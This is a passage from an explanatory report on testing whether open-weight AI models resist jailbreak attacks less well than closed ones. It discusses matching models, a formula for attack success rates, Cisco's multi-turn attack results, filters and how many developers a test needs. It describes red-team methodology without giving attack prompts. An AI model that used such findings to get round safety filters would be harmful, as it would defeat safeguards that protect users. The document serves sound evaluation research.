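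Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI judged its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but its cyber capability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The right closed model to compare it with therefore depends on the subject of the test. Both closed models are also several months older than GLM-5.2, so matching by capability gives the open-weight developer the advantage of more time to learn from other companies' safety research.

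Open and closed models are hard to match on capability. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap between them by almost a factor of two. If so, a tester who relies on public scores will pair an open-weight model with a more capable closed one. The analysis also warns that a poor hosting company can make an open-weight model look worse than it is.

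CAISI has matched models by capability and price to compare their costs, but not their security. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it excluded US models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only one. The same rule would be useful in a security test because it would show buyers the realistic alternative, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of openness. An open-weight model may be cheap because several hosts compete to offer it, so its closest match on price might be a company's smallest closed model, with less safety training than that company's flagship.

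Matching models by country is also difficult. In a joint report, the US House Committee on Homeland Security (November 2026) finds that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative to Chinese models at the price and performance customers want. A test of the most popular open-weight models will therefore largely test Chinese ones. Researchers who care more about the cause of the gap than about market share can still include American models such as GPT-OSS, Nemotron and Inkling.

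### A test that would isolate openness

With enough models, a researcher could try to separate the causes statistically, using a formula such as:

ASR = developer's level + a × capability + b × release date + c × openness

Here c is the difference that remains between open and closed models from the same developer with the same capability and release date. If each developer offers only one kind of model, no calculation can separate the effect of openness from the effect of the developer. The estimate of c therefore depends entirely on developers that offer both.

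It is simpler to compare those companies' models directly. OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Mistral have all published some models and kept others closed. For each developer, the researcher would pair an open-weight model with the closed one nearest to it in capability and release date, then calculate:

effect of openness = average over developers of (ASR of open model − ASR of closed model)

Applied to developers P and Q, this gives the correct answer of zero.

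Cisco's two studies contain rough pairs of this kind, with opposite results. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 40% of the time against OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B and 25% of the time against its closed GPT-5.4. For Google, the rates were 26% against the open-weight Gemma 3 1B and 73% against the closed Gemini 3 Pro. These pairs can't settle the question because the studies used different procedures and Gemma was too small for a fair comparison. But they don't suggest that open-weight models are less robust across all developers.

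A proper test would use the same requests, attacks, number of attempts and judge for both models in each pair, and test both in the same weeks. It would also need to account for filters, ideally by having the developer give the researcher access to the closed model with its filters off. Otherwise, the researcher could put the same independent filter around both models. That would narrow the difference in filtering but not remove it, because the closed model might still have its company's own filters.

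The number of developers limits how certain the answer can be. Testing 50 OpenAI models would give a precise answer about OpenAI but very little information about other developers. A researcher who looked only at the direction of each difference would need at least six developers, all with the same result, to meet the usual 5% standard. Five would not be enough, by the same reasoning as for the five requests that separated o1 from Claude in Cisco's test.

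Even in a well-matched pair, a company may have trained the open model differently because it intended to publish it, as OpenAI did when it reduced the biology material in GPT-OSS's training data. Whether to count that difference as an effect of openness depends on the purpose of the comparison. A regulator deciding whether to discourage open releases should count it, because the company might not take the extra care if it kept its models closed. A researcher studying whether the same training works equally well in both kinds of model should exclude it.

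The cleanest test would be possible if a company published the weights of a model it had previously offered only through its API. Researchers could compare the service with the downloaded copy, as in the study of access routes proposed earlier, to see how much robustness the service had added. They could then use the weights to search for attacks and measure how much more successful an attacker is with them than without them.
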